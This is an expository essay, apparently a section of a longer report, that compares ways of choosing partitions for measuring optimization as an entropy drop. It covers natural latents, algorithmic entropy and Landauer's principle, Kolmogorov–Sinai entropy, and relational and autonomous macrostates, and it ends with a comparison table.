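Some readers have described natural latents as a generalization of causal states, the groups of histories that give the same forecasts. The two are closely related when the parts are a system's past and future. The causal state always mediates between the past and the future, and the past always determines it. It is a natural latent only if the future alone also determines it.

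The even process passes this test. The number of 1s between consecutive 0s is always even, so the number since the last 0 and the number still to come before the next 0 are either both odd or both even. An observer who sees only the future can therefore recover the causal state by counting the 1s before the next 0. This makes the state an exact natural latent, with 0.918 bits of entropy.

The weather in the Land of Oz has no natural latent. For someone who records the full weather, the causal state is today's weather. The future doesn't determine that state, because rain tomorrow can follow any weather today, and even the whole future gives only 0.12 of the state's 1.5 bits. No other latent works either, because only a constant can be determined with certainty from both the past and the future, and a constant would leave the 0.12 bits they share unexplained.

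When an exact natural latent between past and future exists, it is the same partition as the causal state. The latent forecasts as well as the whole history, so by Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem it determines the causal state. The causal state mediates between past and future, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem it determines the latent. Natural latents are more general in that they apply to any division into parts, not only past and future. But they are also more demanding, because every process of the kind Shalizi and Crutchfield study has causal states, and many of these processes have no natural latent.

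The extra requirement causes a problem for the entropy-drop measure. Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for latents between a system's state at one time and its state much later, when some component, such as the energy of an isolated gas, has stayed almost constant and everything else has been scrambled. Such a latent has the same value at both times, so its entropy can't fall. The door with a spring closer is an extreme case, because the only natural latent between its starting and final states is a constant.

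## Algorithmic entropy: measuring a single state without chosen macrovariables

Algorithmic entropy assigns a number of bits to a single state, based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Unlike a natural latent, it doesn't depend on a probability distribution or a division into parts.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have a very short program. So do the first million binary digits of pi, although they look random. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs to print most strings. Bennett points out in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) that programs ten bits shorter than a string can print at most 1 in 1,024 strings of that length.

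### An entropy for one state

In 1994 the computer scientist Péter Gács used this idea to define an entropy for physical states. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, build a version of thermodynamics on his definition. They divide phase space into cells and label each cell with a string $x$. The *algorithmic entropy* of a state in cell $x$ is

$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2 \pi(x),$$

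where $\pi(x)$ is the size of the cell. The formula resembles coarse-grained entropy, with the length of the cell's shortest description in place of $-\log_2 p_i$. It adds the bits needed to name the cell to the bits needed to pick out a microstate inside it, and it uses no probabilities.

If all the cells have equal size, the size term is the same for every state. Choosing the cell as the unit of volume makes that term zero, so the entropy is $K(x)$. If the cells are the usual macrostates of a gas, the size term dominates, and the algorithmic entropy is almost exactly Boltzmann's. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that writing down a hundred macrovariables to a dozen significant figures each takes a few thousand bits, whereas the size term exceeds 10²⁰ bits even for a cubic centimetre of gas.

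Fine cells usually give the same answer. Anyone can describe a state by naming a set $B$ that contains it and then giving its position in a list of the members, so for equal cells

$$K(x) \le K(B) + \log_2 |B| + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant that doesn't depend on the state. If $B$ is simple to describe, the two sides nearly agree for most of its members. Ebtekar and Hutter's example is a bookshelf, whose entropy one can estimate by counting the arrangements that fit the way the books are sorted. Such an estimate is only an upper limit, because a particular arrangement may have some further pattern.

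### A second law for single states

For a Markovian partition and dynamics that preserve volume, Ebtekar and Hutter prove that algorithmic entropy rarely falls by much. Over a time $\Delta t$, the probability that it falls by more than

$$K(\Delta t) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}$$

bits is less than $\delta$, apart from a small constant. The logarithm allows for luck, since shuffling a deck could happen to sort it.

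The other term allows for entropy falling at a well-chosen moment. Suppose a counter with a million binary digits goes up by one at every tick. At most moments its reading has no short description, but eventually it returns to zero, which has a short one. You can work out the present reading from the number of ticks remaining until then, so the fall in entropy can't exceed the length of that number's description by more than a constant. In practice this allowance is small, because any whole number of Planck times (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each) up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits to describe. A fall of more than about 1,200 bits therefore has a probability below 1 in 2^1000.

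If the dynamics on the cells are deterministic and reversible, the entropy hardly changes, because it can rise or fall by at most the length of a description of the law of motion. This extends the earlier result about fine-grained entropy to individual states and means substantial increases require randomness.

Ebtekar and Hutter use a toy model to show how a reversible system can supply that randomness. Every microstate in the model carries an endless string of hidden digits, and at each step one digit determines which cell the system enters next. The motion is deterministic, but if the digits start out random, the cells follow a Markov chain and their algorithmic entropy tends to rise. This partition fails the strict lumpability test because microstates in the same cell can move to different cells. It is Markovian only for suitable starting distributions, so the earlier proof that every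 partition that passes the test gives an entropy drop of zero does not apply to it.

They also prove a version of Landauer's principle. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that clearing a memory must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat for each bit erased, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature of the surroundings. In the algorithmic version, the bits are the fall in the memory's description length:

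$$Q \gtrsim kT\ln 2\,\,[K(\text{before}) - K(\text{after})].$$

Small violations can happen by chance, with the same logarithmic allowance as in the second law.

### A million-bit memory

Suppose a memory holds a million bits, about half of them ones. Nearly all of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings fit that description, so someone who knows only this assigns the memory almost exactly a million bits of entropy. But if a 3,000-bit program printed the string, its algorithmic entropy is at most about 3,000 bits.

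At 300 kelvin, erasing the memory without regard to its contents releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Landauer's limit for the 3,000 bits is 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The difference of 997,000 bits corresponds to about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, enough to lift a one-nanogram speck of dust by 0.3 millimetres.

Bennett's method for avoiding the waste uses a computer that can run in reverse. The computer runs the program to make a second copy of the string, recording each step. It uses the copy to cancel the original, bit by bit, as one register cancelled the other in the earlier example. Then it runs the program backwards, which removes the copy and the record of steps. The memory is now blank except for the 3,000-bit program.

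Bennett notes that a tape of $N$ zeros can serve as fuel, turning $NkT\ln 2$ of heat into work as its bits become random, just as a compressed gas can push a piston as it expands. A tape with the digits of pi has almost the same fuel value, because a reversible computer can convert it to zeros. A typical tape of coin flips has no fuel value, but seven identical copies of it have the fuel value of six blank tapes, because a reversible computer can use one copy to reset the other six to zeros.

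### Whether entropy belongs to the state

Daniel C argues that algorithmic entropy is the kind that matters, because it determines how much free memory Maxwell's demon has left. The memory holds a used string, then a 1 as an end marker, then zeros, and the number of zeros is the remaining capacity. If the used string is compressible, the demon can shorten it and gain zeros.

The demon's ability to sort molecules can't depend on what an outsider knows about its memory, but an entropy calculated from the outsider's probabilities does. An outsider with no idea what the memory holds gives it the maximum entropy, which suggests that the demon can do no more work, while one who knows every bit gives it zero entropy, which suggests that all the memory is available. Daniel C concludes that the relevant entropy must be a property of the memory's state, as description length is.

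Ebtekar and Hutter make a similar point about a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Gibbs–Shannon entropy, averaged over the two outcomes, predicts about half a charge of work. But the robot will do either a full charge of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of the actual state gives the right figure in both cases.

Learning what is in the demon's memory doesn't reduce the memory's own algorithmic entropy. Daniel C explains why it can seem to by including the learner in the physical system. New knowledge has to be stored somewhere, such as in the learner's brain, and the stored copy shares information with the memory. Suppose the memory holds a million random bits and an outsider learns 400,000 of them. The memory's algorithmic entropy is still a million bits, but given what the outsider knows, its shortest description is only 600,000 bits long. The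 outsider can use the copy to clear the 400,000 known bits from the memory without producing heat. So the demon seems to have gained capacity, but the gain comes from the outsider's copy.

The argument rules out dependence on an outsider's beliefs but not on the demon's abilities. Jaynes could agree that nobody's opinion changes what the demon can do, and reply that the relevant description is the one that matches the demon's instruments. The separated argon, for example, yielded no work until someone had a Whifnium piston, whatever the length of its shortest description. Algorithmic entropy gives the work available to a device that can exploit any pattern in the state, and a particular demon may not be able to do that.

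### What someone still has to choose

The formula for algorithmic entropy requires a partition of the state space into cells, a way to encode each cell as a string, and a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. None of these involves macrovariables such as pressure, but each can change the resulting entropy.

Ebtekar and Hutter recommend fine cells, made by rounding each particle's position and momentum to high precision. The exact precision usually matters little. If we split a cell into $n$ equal parts by a simple rule, the size term falls by log₂ $n$, but naming one of the parts takes about log₂ $n$ more bits, so the changes cancel. An original calculation from the same definitions shows that splitting raises the entropy by at most a constant, and lowers it by more than about $k$ bits for at most 1 in 2^k of the parts. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026)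 describes the algorithmic entropies for different partitions as approximations of one fine-grained entropy, so they depend less on the partition than Boltzmann's entropy does.

But for unusual states the difference can be enormous. Suppose we group the strings in the million-bit memory by how many ones they contain.

| What the memory holds | Cells are counts of ones | Cells are single strings |
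|---|---|---|
| Output of the 3,000-bit program | About 1,000,000 | At most about 3,000 |
| Coin flips | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| All zeros | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The coarse cells hide the program's pattern, so the algorithmic entropy changes by 997,000 bits. Fine cells can also leave out useful information. If they record each argon atom's position and momentum but not whether it is A1 or A2, the algorithmic entropy omits the one bit per molecule that the pistons use. It is also an open problem which partitions of realistic systems are even approximately Markovian, and the second law above assumes that such a partition exists.

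The effect of the encoding is easier to limit. Switching encodings changes $K$ by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, and for standard number formats that program is short. An encoding could give a very short label to one particular random string, but its translator would then have to contain that string.

Changing the universal computer has a similar effect, limited by the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately large program of 12 gibibytes, about 10¹¹ bits, and find that it changes the entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. This is negligible next to the 5.76 joules per kelvin in Jaynes's argon example, but the program is 100,000 times the size of the million-bit memory. Even with a 10-kilobyte program, the uncertainty would be 8% of the memory. The problem is worse for a deck of cards,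 where a program of only seven bytes, or 56 bits, is longer than the 48.8 bits that separate a shuffled deck from one with its reds on top.

In principle, a computer with a million random bits built in could describe them very briefly. Ebtekar and Hutter exclude such machines by requiring a realistic computer to have a microscopic control head, which is too small to hold much data. They suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple, but leave a rigorous argument for future work.

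### A quantity that nobody can compute

Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a shorter program lowers the limit, but no general procedure can show that no shorter program exists. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that nobody can even establish a large lower limit for a particular string. If someone could, a short program could search for a string with a proven complexity of at least a million bits and print the first one it found. That program would be a short description of the string, so the string's complexity could not be a million bits.

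Ebtekar and Hutter argue that an entropy with a second law has to be uncomputable in this way. Suppose we could compute large lower bounds for some rival entropy. A short program could then find a state where that entropy is high, and a reversible computer could use the same program to erase the state. The entropy would then fall sharply with no compensating increase elsewhere.

A drawback of algorithmic entropy is that it ignores how long a computation takes. Suppose the memory holds a million zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key. A short program containing the cipher and the key can print the contents, so the algorithmic entropy is low. But without the key, no practical test can distinguish the contents from coin flips, and trying every key could take 2^256 attempts.

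An outsider who learns the key can clear the whole memory. The key shares only about 256 bits of information with the memory, however, so under Daniel C's account of learning, the outsider gains only 256 bits. Although the rest of the capacity was already there in principle, what a person can do with the memory in practice depends heavily on whether they know the key. Adding a running-time penalty to program length would make the encrypted memory count as nearly random, but someone would have to choose the penalty.

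### Order without a goal

Daniel C equates the capacity to do work with the capacity to optimize. Even if that is right, it concerns the resources an optimizer has. It doesn't establish whether a fall in a subsystem's algorithmic entropy measures what the optimizer has achieved. Such a measure would have an advantage over the ordinary entropy-drop measure when we know a memory's exact starting state. The memory's fine-grained entropy is then already zero and can't fall, but its algorithmic entropy may still be a million bits, so clearing the memory counts as a large change even in a single run.

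But a goal state can be complex. Suppose someone copies a million-bit compressed photograph from a backup into a blank memory. Compression has removed most of the patterns, so the memory's algorithmic entropy rises by nearly a million bits. If the goal was to restore exactly this file, the copying scores a million bits on the rank measure. If a fault later wipes the memory, its algorithmic entropy falls by as much as it rose, although nobody wanted the memory wiped.

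Physical processes show the same mismatch on a much larger scale. A gram of water loses about 1.3 × 10²³ bits of entropy when it freezes, whether in an ice tray or in a pipe about to burst.

A deterministic search can also optimize strongly without lowering algorithmic entropy. Suppose a computer examines 2^1000 designs for a bridge and writes the best one into a blank memory. The rank measure counts this as 1,000 bits of optimization. But the search program and the problem statement together are enough to specify the design, so the memory's algorithmic entropy rises by at most their combined length plus a constant.

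Algorithmic entropy does, however, limit the optimization that anyone can claim for a simple goal. This is an original consequence of the bound used for the bookshelf. Suppose there are $N$ equal cells, the system reaches $x$, and $B$ is the set of outcomes at least as good as $x$. The rank measure is log₂ $N$ − log₂ |$B$|, so rearranging the bound gives

$$\text{rank measure} \le [\log_2 N - K(x)] + K(B) + c.$$

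The quantity in square brackets is the state's *negentropy*, the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. A typical string of a thousand coin flips has negentropy close to zero, so any goal that gives it a score of 1,000 bits must take about 1,000 bits to describe. This is Yudkowsky's safeguard against choosing a preference after seeing the result. The photograph also has little negentropy, and its score of a million bits is matched by the million bits needed to specify the file.

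The limit applies to every goal, including ones that nobody has. A blank memory has almost a million bits of negentropy, enough for a score of a million bits on the goal "all zeros", whether someone cleared the memory on purpose or it lost power.

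## Can any partition be independent of the observer?

Algorithmic entropy still requires someone to choose cells, an encoding and a computer, and every other candidate also leaves something open. This may or may not make measured optimization depend on the observer, because "independent of the observer" can mean at least four things. A measurement is *invariant* if it comes out the same under every partition. A partition is *dynamical* if the system's laws of motion alone determine it, *convergent* if all suitable observers would arrive at it, and *relational* if it is a physical fact about an observer and a system together, just as whether a key fits depends on both the key and the lock.

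The philosopher Robert Nozick took invariance to be the root of objectivity. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) illustrates this with flowers, which look different to humans and bumblebees, so a flower's appearance is not objective in this sense. The entropy drop isn't either, since the register swap gives +2, 0 or −2 bits depending on the partition. But mathematicians can remove a partition from a definition by taking the largest value that any partition gives.

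### Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy

Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai used this method in the late 1950s to measure how unpredictable a system is. Choose a partition $P$, record which cell the system is in at each of $n$ successive steps, and let $H_n(P)$ be the entropy of the whole record. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is

$$h = \sup_P\; \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{H_n(P)}{n},$$

where "sup" (supremum) means the smallest number that no partition exceeds. The result is the number of new bits per step that the best possible record keeps revealing.

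For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step and drop the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, its digits are like fair coin flips.

| What the observer records | Bits in $n$ readings | Bits per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
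| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the number is below 1/4 | At most 0.81$n$ | At most 0.81 |
| Which half it is in | $n$ | 1 |
| Which quarter it is in | $n$ + 1 | 1 |
| Which of 1,024 equal parts it is in | $n$ + 9 | 1 |

An observer who records quarters sees two digits at a time, but one of them reappears in the next reading. The extra precision therefore adds only one bit to the whole record, and dividing by $n$ makes that bit negligible. No partition can give more than 1 bit per step, so the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is 1.

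Individual partitions still give different answers, as the first two rows show. The definition avoids this problem because dividing the range more finely eventually stops changing the answer. *Information Anatomy on Partition Space* (Jackson, James and colleagues, 2023) explains that an instrument must be accurate enough but can then be as fine as one likes. An accurate enough partition is called *generating*, which means that long enough records from it are enough to distinguish almost all the microstates.

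Jackson and colleagues also split the entropy rate into a "bound" part, which affects future measurements, and an "ephemeral" part, which does not. They report that the split depends strongly on the generating partition. In the doubling example, recording halves makes every reading an independent coin flip, so the whole bit is ephemeral. Recording quarters makes each new digit appear again in the next reading, so the whole bit is bound. In simulations of two standard chaotic systems, they found that both parts reach their extreme values at the coarsest generating partition. They suggest that this partition, the simplest "good enough" instrument, might have a special role.

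### Why the largest entropy drop is uninformative

An original argument shows that the same method fails for the entropy-drop measure. If no microstate is possible both at the start and at the end of a process, a partition can give each starting microstate its own cell and merge all other microstates into one. The cell entropy then equals the full starting uncertainty at the start and zero at the end. No partition can give a larger drop, so the supremum is the starting uncertainty, whatever the process did. This generalizes the earlier result that 2^k equally likely starting states allow readings from +k to −k.

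Start and end states rarely overlap when their description includes a clock. Suppose a memory holds ten random bits, and a separate flag changes from 0 to 1 when a process finishes. The table gives the largest and smallest drops in cell entropy over all partitions, for this memory and for one that starts blank.

| What the process does | Largest drop | Smallest drop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears ten random bits | 10 | 0 | 10 |
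| Leaves ten random bits alone | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fills a blank memory with ten random bits | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Leaving the memory alone is as strong an optimization as clearing it when measured by the largest drop. The smallest drop is minus the final uncertainty, so the sum of the largest and smallest drops is the fine-grained entropy drop. This sum doesn't depend on a partition and correctly distinguishes the three processes, but it is always zero in a closed reversible system.

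Accounting for cell size makes the supremum depend on irrelevant parts of the system. Adding twenty unused bits, which always hold 0, to the memory and its flag gives 2^31 microstates. If each possible end state has its own cell and all other microstates share one, a process that leaves the memory alone lowers the coarse-grained entropy from almost exactly 31 bits to 10. Each further unused bit increases this 21-bit drop by one bit. A reader used dummy variables in a similar way against Flint's definition.

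Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy avoids both problems because it averages over an unlimited number of steps, which removes any contribution that occurs only once. The same averaging can't fix the entropy drop, which is itself a one-time difference. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy also can't replace the entropy drop, because it measures how fast a system keeps producing new information, not whether the system ends up in a narrower range of states.

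Taking the largest value works for the rank measure when cells are weighted by size, because merging states that are next to each other in the ranking cannot raise the value above the one computed on the exact microstates. The result still depends on the goal and the default probabilities.

### What the dynamics alone can select

A partition might still be privileged if the system's own dynamics singled it out. The register swap gives a simple reason to doubt that they do, and this argument is also original. The dynamics only exchange the contents of the two registers, so they stay the same if we exchange the names S and R. A method that receives only the dynamics therefore can't tell S from R. It may select both the partition by S and the one by R, or neither, but not exactly one of them. When S starts random and R starts at 00, these two partitions give +2 and −2 bits, so the dynamics alone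 don't determine whether the swap was optimization or its reverse.

The argument also applies to systems without an obvious symmetry. Let $T$ be the rule that takes each microstate of a closed, reversible, finite system to the next one, and rename every microstate $x$ as its successor, $T(x)$. The list of moves doesn't change, because "$x$ leads to $T(x)$" becomes "$T(x)$ leads to $T(T(x))$", which was already on the list. A method that uses only this list, and ignores the arbitrary names of the microstates, must therefore select the same partition before and after the renaming. So if it selects exactly one partition, the dynamics must carry every cell of that partition onto another cell or onto itself. Because $T$ is reversible, each cell is carried onto one of the same size, so the coarse-grained entropy stays constant. Every method of this kind therefore measures zero optimization in such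 a system, whatever state the system starts in.

One possible solution is to give the method more information, such as the starting probabilities, so that it always selects the register that begins random. The swap would then score +2 bits. But a second swap would start with R random and S at 00, so the method would select R and score another +2 bits. The total would be 4 bits of optimization, even though the registers would be back in their original state. An observer who always uses S measures +2 and then −2, which adds up to zero.

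Spatial information is more useful but doesn't settle this case. Wentworth's appeal to locality is a reason to partition by one register rather than by a mix of bits from both. But if the two registers are identical boxes side by side, they are mirror images of each other, and only something outside them, such as the observer's position, can distinguish the left one from the right.

The argument has less force for open systems, whose dynamics include random moves. In the example with two independent bits, A and B follow different rules, so no symmetry prevents a method from selecting one over the other. Hoel's original and revised scores each select a different partition, and the dynamics don't determine which score to use.

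*On Macrostates in Complex Multi-Scale Systems* (Atmanspacher, 2016) separates the question of whether a partition is stable under the motion of the microstates from the question of how to identify which of the resulting macrostates are relevant or meaningful. Shalizi and Moore similarly use the dynamics to complete a partition that an observer has begun. This avoids the symmetry argument, because an observer who starts by measuring S has already distinguished it from R.

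### What agreement between observers would show

Convergence among observers requires less of the system than independence from them does. If all suitable observers arrived at the same partition, they could check each other's bit counts. Their agreement would also need an explanation, which might be that the partition reflects some real feature of the system.

In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó prove a result that supports this inference under one condition. In their terms, an observer tracks a system if some set of the observer's states corresponds one-to-one with a set of the system's macrostates. If one observer tracks the system and a second observer's readings always match the first's, then the second also tracks it, and the two share a set of macrostates. Their example is a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer in the same gas. The temperature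 of the gas best explains why the two agree.

The condition matters because two observers can agree perfectly without tracking the system. In another of their examples, two observers always match, but each matching pair of readings can occur with either of the system's two states. Similarly, two pressure dials turned by the same motor would always agree, even if neither were connected to the boiler. Neural networks that learned from the same human record raise a weaker form of this worry.

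Two observers can also track the same system without sharing any informative partition. Gömöri and colleagues give an example with three states, in which one observer can't tell state 1 from state 2 and the other can't tell state 2 from state 3. Suppose the three states are equally likely by default and a process reliably produces state 1, its goal. The second observer can recognize state 1 and measures log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of optimization. The first knows only that the system is in state 1 or 2 and measures log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. If the goal is state 3 instead, the two measurements are swapped.

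This example suggests a general difficulty with pooling observers. The only partition that both observers can read off has a single cell, since state 2 links state 1 to state 3. Adding observers can make this common partition coarser but never finer. If the observers instead combine their records, each new observer makes the combined partition finer or leaves it unchanged. If the class of suitable observers is broad enough, the common partition coarsens to one cell and the combined partition approaches the exact microstates. Both extremes give an entropy drop of zero in a closed reversible system. A useful result therefore depends on restricting the class, and the restriction needs its own justification. For example, requiring that observers can forecast a gas's behaviour would favour pressure over the position of a trapped molecule.

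Nor would convergence show that the shared partition suits a particular goal, as the 36-pixel board illustrates.

### Macrostates as facts about an instrument and a system

In *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, the philosophers Hemmo and Shenker describe macrostates as relational. As Gömöri and colleagues present this account, macrostates depend on the observer but are still objective, because they come from a physical interaction. Norton disputes Hemmo and Shenker's claim that Maxwell's demon is possible, but one can accept their account of macrostates without accepting that claim.

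When someone puts a thermometer into a gas, the interaction allows only some joint states of the two. Each mercury level is compatible with many arrangements of the thermometer's atoms and of the gas's atoms. If different levels always go with different sets of gas microstates, and those sets together cover every possible microstate, then the sets are the macrostates of the gas relative to that thermometer. A pressure gauge may divide the same microstates differently. These divisions don't depend on anyone's beliefs, since the thermometer would be correlated with the gas even if nobody looked at it.

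Gömöri and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the account, make it mathematically exact. They put two joint states allowed by the interaction in the same group if a chain of allowed joint states connects them, where each step changes only the instrument's microstate or only the system's. The system states in each group make up one macrostate. These are the finest macrostates that the instrument provides, and merging them gives coarser ones.

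Suppose a system has microstates 1 to 4 and a sensor has microstates a to d. If the interaction allows a and b to occur only with 1 and 2, and c and d only with 3 and 4, there are two macrostates, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If a fault also allows b to occur with 3, however rarely, then b connects 2 and 3, the two groups merge, and the sensor no longer defines any informative macrostate.

This strictness is a problem for the account because every real instrument makes errors. Even a perfect thermometer shows the wrong temperature until it has warmed up, so some joint states that pair a gas with the wrong level are physically possible. Gömöri and colleagues respond by suggesting looser definitions, the loosest of which requires only that the instrument's reading support reliable statistical inferences about the system. They also consider excluding the joint states that occur before the thermometer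 and the gas reach equilibrium. Both repairs are sensible, but the first requires someone to decide how reliable the inferences must be, and the second requires someone to decide when a measurement is finished.

Gömöri and colleagues, crediting Hemmo and Shenker, also stress that the sets of microstates an observer can distinguish and the sets that obey the laws of thermodynamics have different physical origins, so they need not coincide, although they largely do. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature whether or not anyone measures them. One can imagine a world with the same law but without thermal expansion, heat transfer or any other process that a thermometer could use. Temperature would then still appear in a law of nature without being a macrostate for anyone.

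On the relational account, both observers of the dealer's deck have an objective partition. One is defined by a colour sensor and the other by a device that reads only the topmost heart. The account doesn't rank the two devices, and it specifies the cells of each partition but not a goal or a default probability.

Robertson and Prunkl defend this kind of objectivity for thermodynamics. In their example, Alice and Bob assign different entropies to the mixing of two gases because only Alice can tell the gases apart, as with Jaynes's argon observers. Some physicists call entropy subjective for this reason. Robertson and Prunkl reply that in special relativity the time between two events also depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on its value in any given frame. They conclude that such quantities are less fundamental than invariant ones but no less objective. The agents needn't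 be human, since what matters is the physical means available for manipulating the system.

The reply works against the charge of subjectivity, but the comparison with relativity fails in a way that matters for measuring optimization. Someone who knows the time and distance between two events in one frame can calculate both in any other frame, and can combine them into an interval that is the same in all frames. Partitions don't convert this way. Alice can work out Bob's description from her own, but Bob can't recover Alice's, and the observer who sees the deck's colours and the one who sees its topmost heart can't recover each other's. The closest counterpart to the interval is the fine-grained entropy drop, which is zero whenever the system is closed and reversible.

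### Macrovariables with laws of their own

Many physicists would say that these difficulties rarely matter in practice. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004), in *On the (Boltzmann) entropy of non-equilibrium systems*, look for macrovariables that obey *autonomous* laws, meaning that their present values determine their later ones. Temperature in a metal bar is an example, because the equation for heat flow gives later temperatures from the present temperature at each point. They add that the actual microstate should be typical of its macrostate, meaning that it behaves like nearly all the other microstates in that macrostate.

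These conditions rule out descriptions that are too coarse. Goldstein and Lebowitz discuss an example from Jaynes, in which a dense fluid starts with more kinetic energy than it will have at equilibrium. If the macrostate records only how many molecules have each position and velocity, the entropy falls as the fluid settles down. This doesn't break the second law, because the fluid's microstate was atypical of that macrostate, most of whose members have a different total energy. Adding the total energy to the description removes the anomaly. The conditions also rule out descriptions with more detail than the large-scale behaviour requires.

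Liouville's theorem also forbids an autonomous law from lowering the Boltzmann entropy of an isolated system, and this constraint doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Goldstein and Lebowitz use it to explain why physicists had to modify the Enskog equation, a standard description of dense gases made of hard spheres. Unlike the modified version, the original apparently allows the entropy to decrease.

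Reasonable choices of macrostates barely affect the result in a large system. Goldstein and Lebowitz consider ink spreading through a glass of water, where the macrostate records the amount of ink in each of many small cubes. The exact number of cubes doesn't change the entropy to leading order, as long as it is small compared with the number of ink molecules. In an estimate made for this report, if 10^22 ink molecules spread from half of the glass to all of it, the entropy rises by about 10^22 bits. Recording exact counts in a million cubes instead of a thousand changes the entropy of the evenly mixed state by about 28 million bits, or roughly three parts in 10^15 of that increase.

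Goldstein and colleagues (2019) accept that this leaves an "anthropomorphic" element, since different physicists may choose different macrovariables and resolutions. They reject Wallace's claim that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective. In their view, the entropy is an objective answer to a question that happens to interest humans, and the arbitrary element matters less as the number of particles grows.

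That is a good defence of thermodynamic entropy, and it also works for a freezer or a furnace, but not for most of the optimization that people want to measure. The dealer's 48.8 bits and the lock's 13.3 are far smaller than the 28 million bits that separate two equally sensible descriptions of the ink. Physicists can ignore that difference because the whole effect is so much larger, but a deck of cards involves too few bits for the choice of description to be ignored.

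The approach is also of little help in studying entropy drops. Its suitable macrovariables are those for which an isolated system's entropy never falls, so anyone who uses them must look for optimization in part of the system and choose that part's boundary. Goldstein and Lebowitz raise the question of how to choose macrostates for general systems out of equilibrium but say they do not resolve it.

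The table compares the candidates by the four meanings. An entry in the last column is conditional on the choices listed beside it.

| Candidate partition | What it fixes | What it leaves to choice | Meanings it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact microstates | The finest reading, with an entropy drop of zero in any closed reversible system | The boundary of the system and what counts as a microstate | Dynamical, but only trivially |
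| Markovian partitions | A list of partitions whose past cells don't help to forecast | Which partition on the list to use | Dynamical for the list, not for any one partition |
| Causal states | The coarsest grouping of histories that forecasts as well as possible | What to observe, how often, and how far ahead to forecast | Relational |
| State space compression | The best trade-off between accuracy and cost | The quantity to predict, the penalties for errors and the prices | Relational, if the user's purposes count as facts about the observer |
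| Highest causal score | The scale at which the chosen score is greatest | The score, the probabilities of interventions and the time step | Dynamical, unless partitions tie |
| Natural latents | One partition for all observers who make the same predictions, when an exact latent exists | The division into parts, the distribution and the tolerated error | Convergent |
| Fine cells with algorithmic entropy | An entropy for each single state, up to a constant | The cells, the encoding and the universal computer | Invariant, approximately, for most states and simple fine partitions |
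| Macrovariables with autonomous laws | The entropy of a large system to leading order | The process of interest, the resolution and the boundary | Invariant, approximately, among reasonable choices; relational |
| The states that an instrument distinguishes | The cells, given the instrument and how it interacts with the system | The instrument and the error rate to tolerate | Relational |
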